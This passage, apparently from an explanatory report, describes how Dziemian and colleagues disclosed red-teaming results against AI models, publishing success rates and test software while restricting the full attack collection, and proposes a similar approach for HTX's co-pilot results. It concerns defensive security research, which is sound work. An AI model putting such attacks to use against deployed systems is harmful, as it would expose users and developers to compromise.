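As a workable compromise, Dziemian and colleagues published the attack success rate for every model and the software for running the tests. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full collection only to the British and American government institutes. The public received 95 attacks, which all worked on an open model but not on any of the commercial ones. HTX could disclose the co-pilot's results in a similar way, since an attacker could not work out from two percentages, measured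 on 100 documents, which documents got through.
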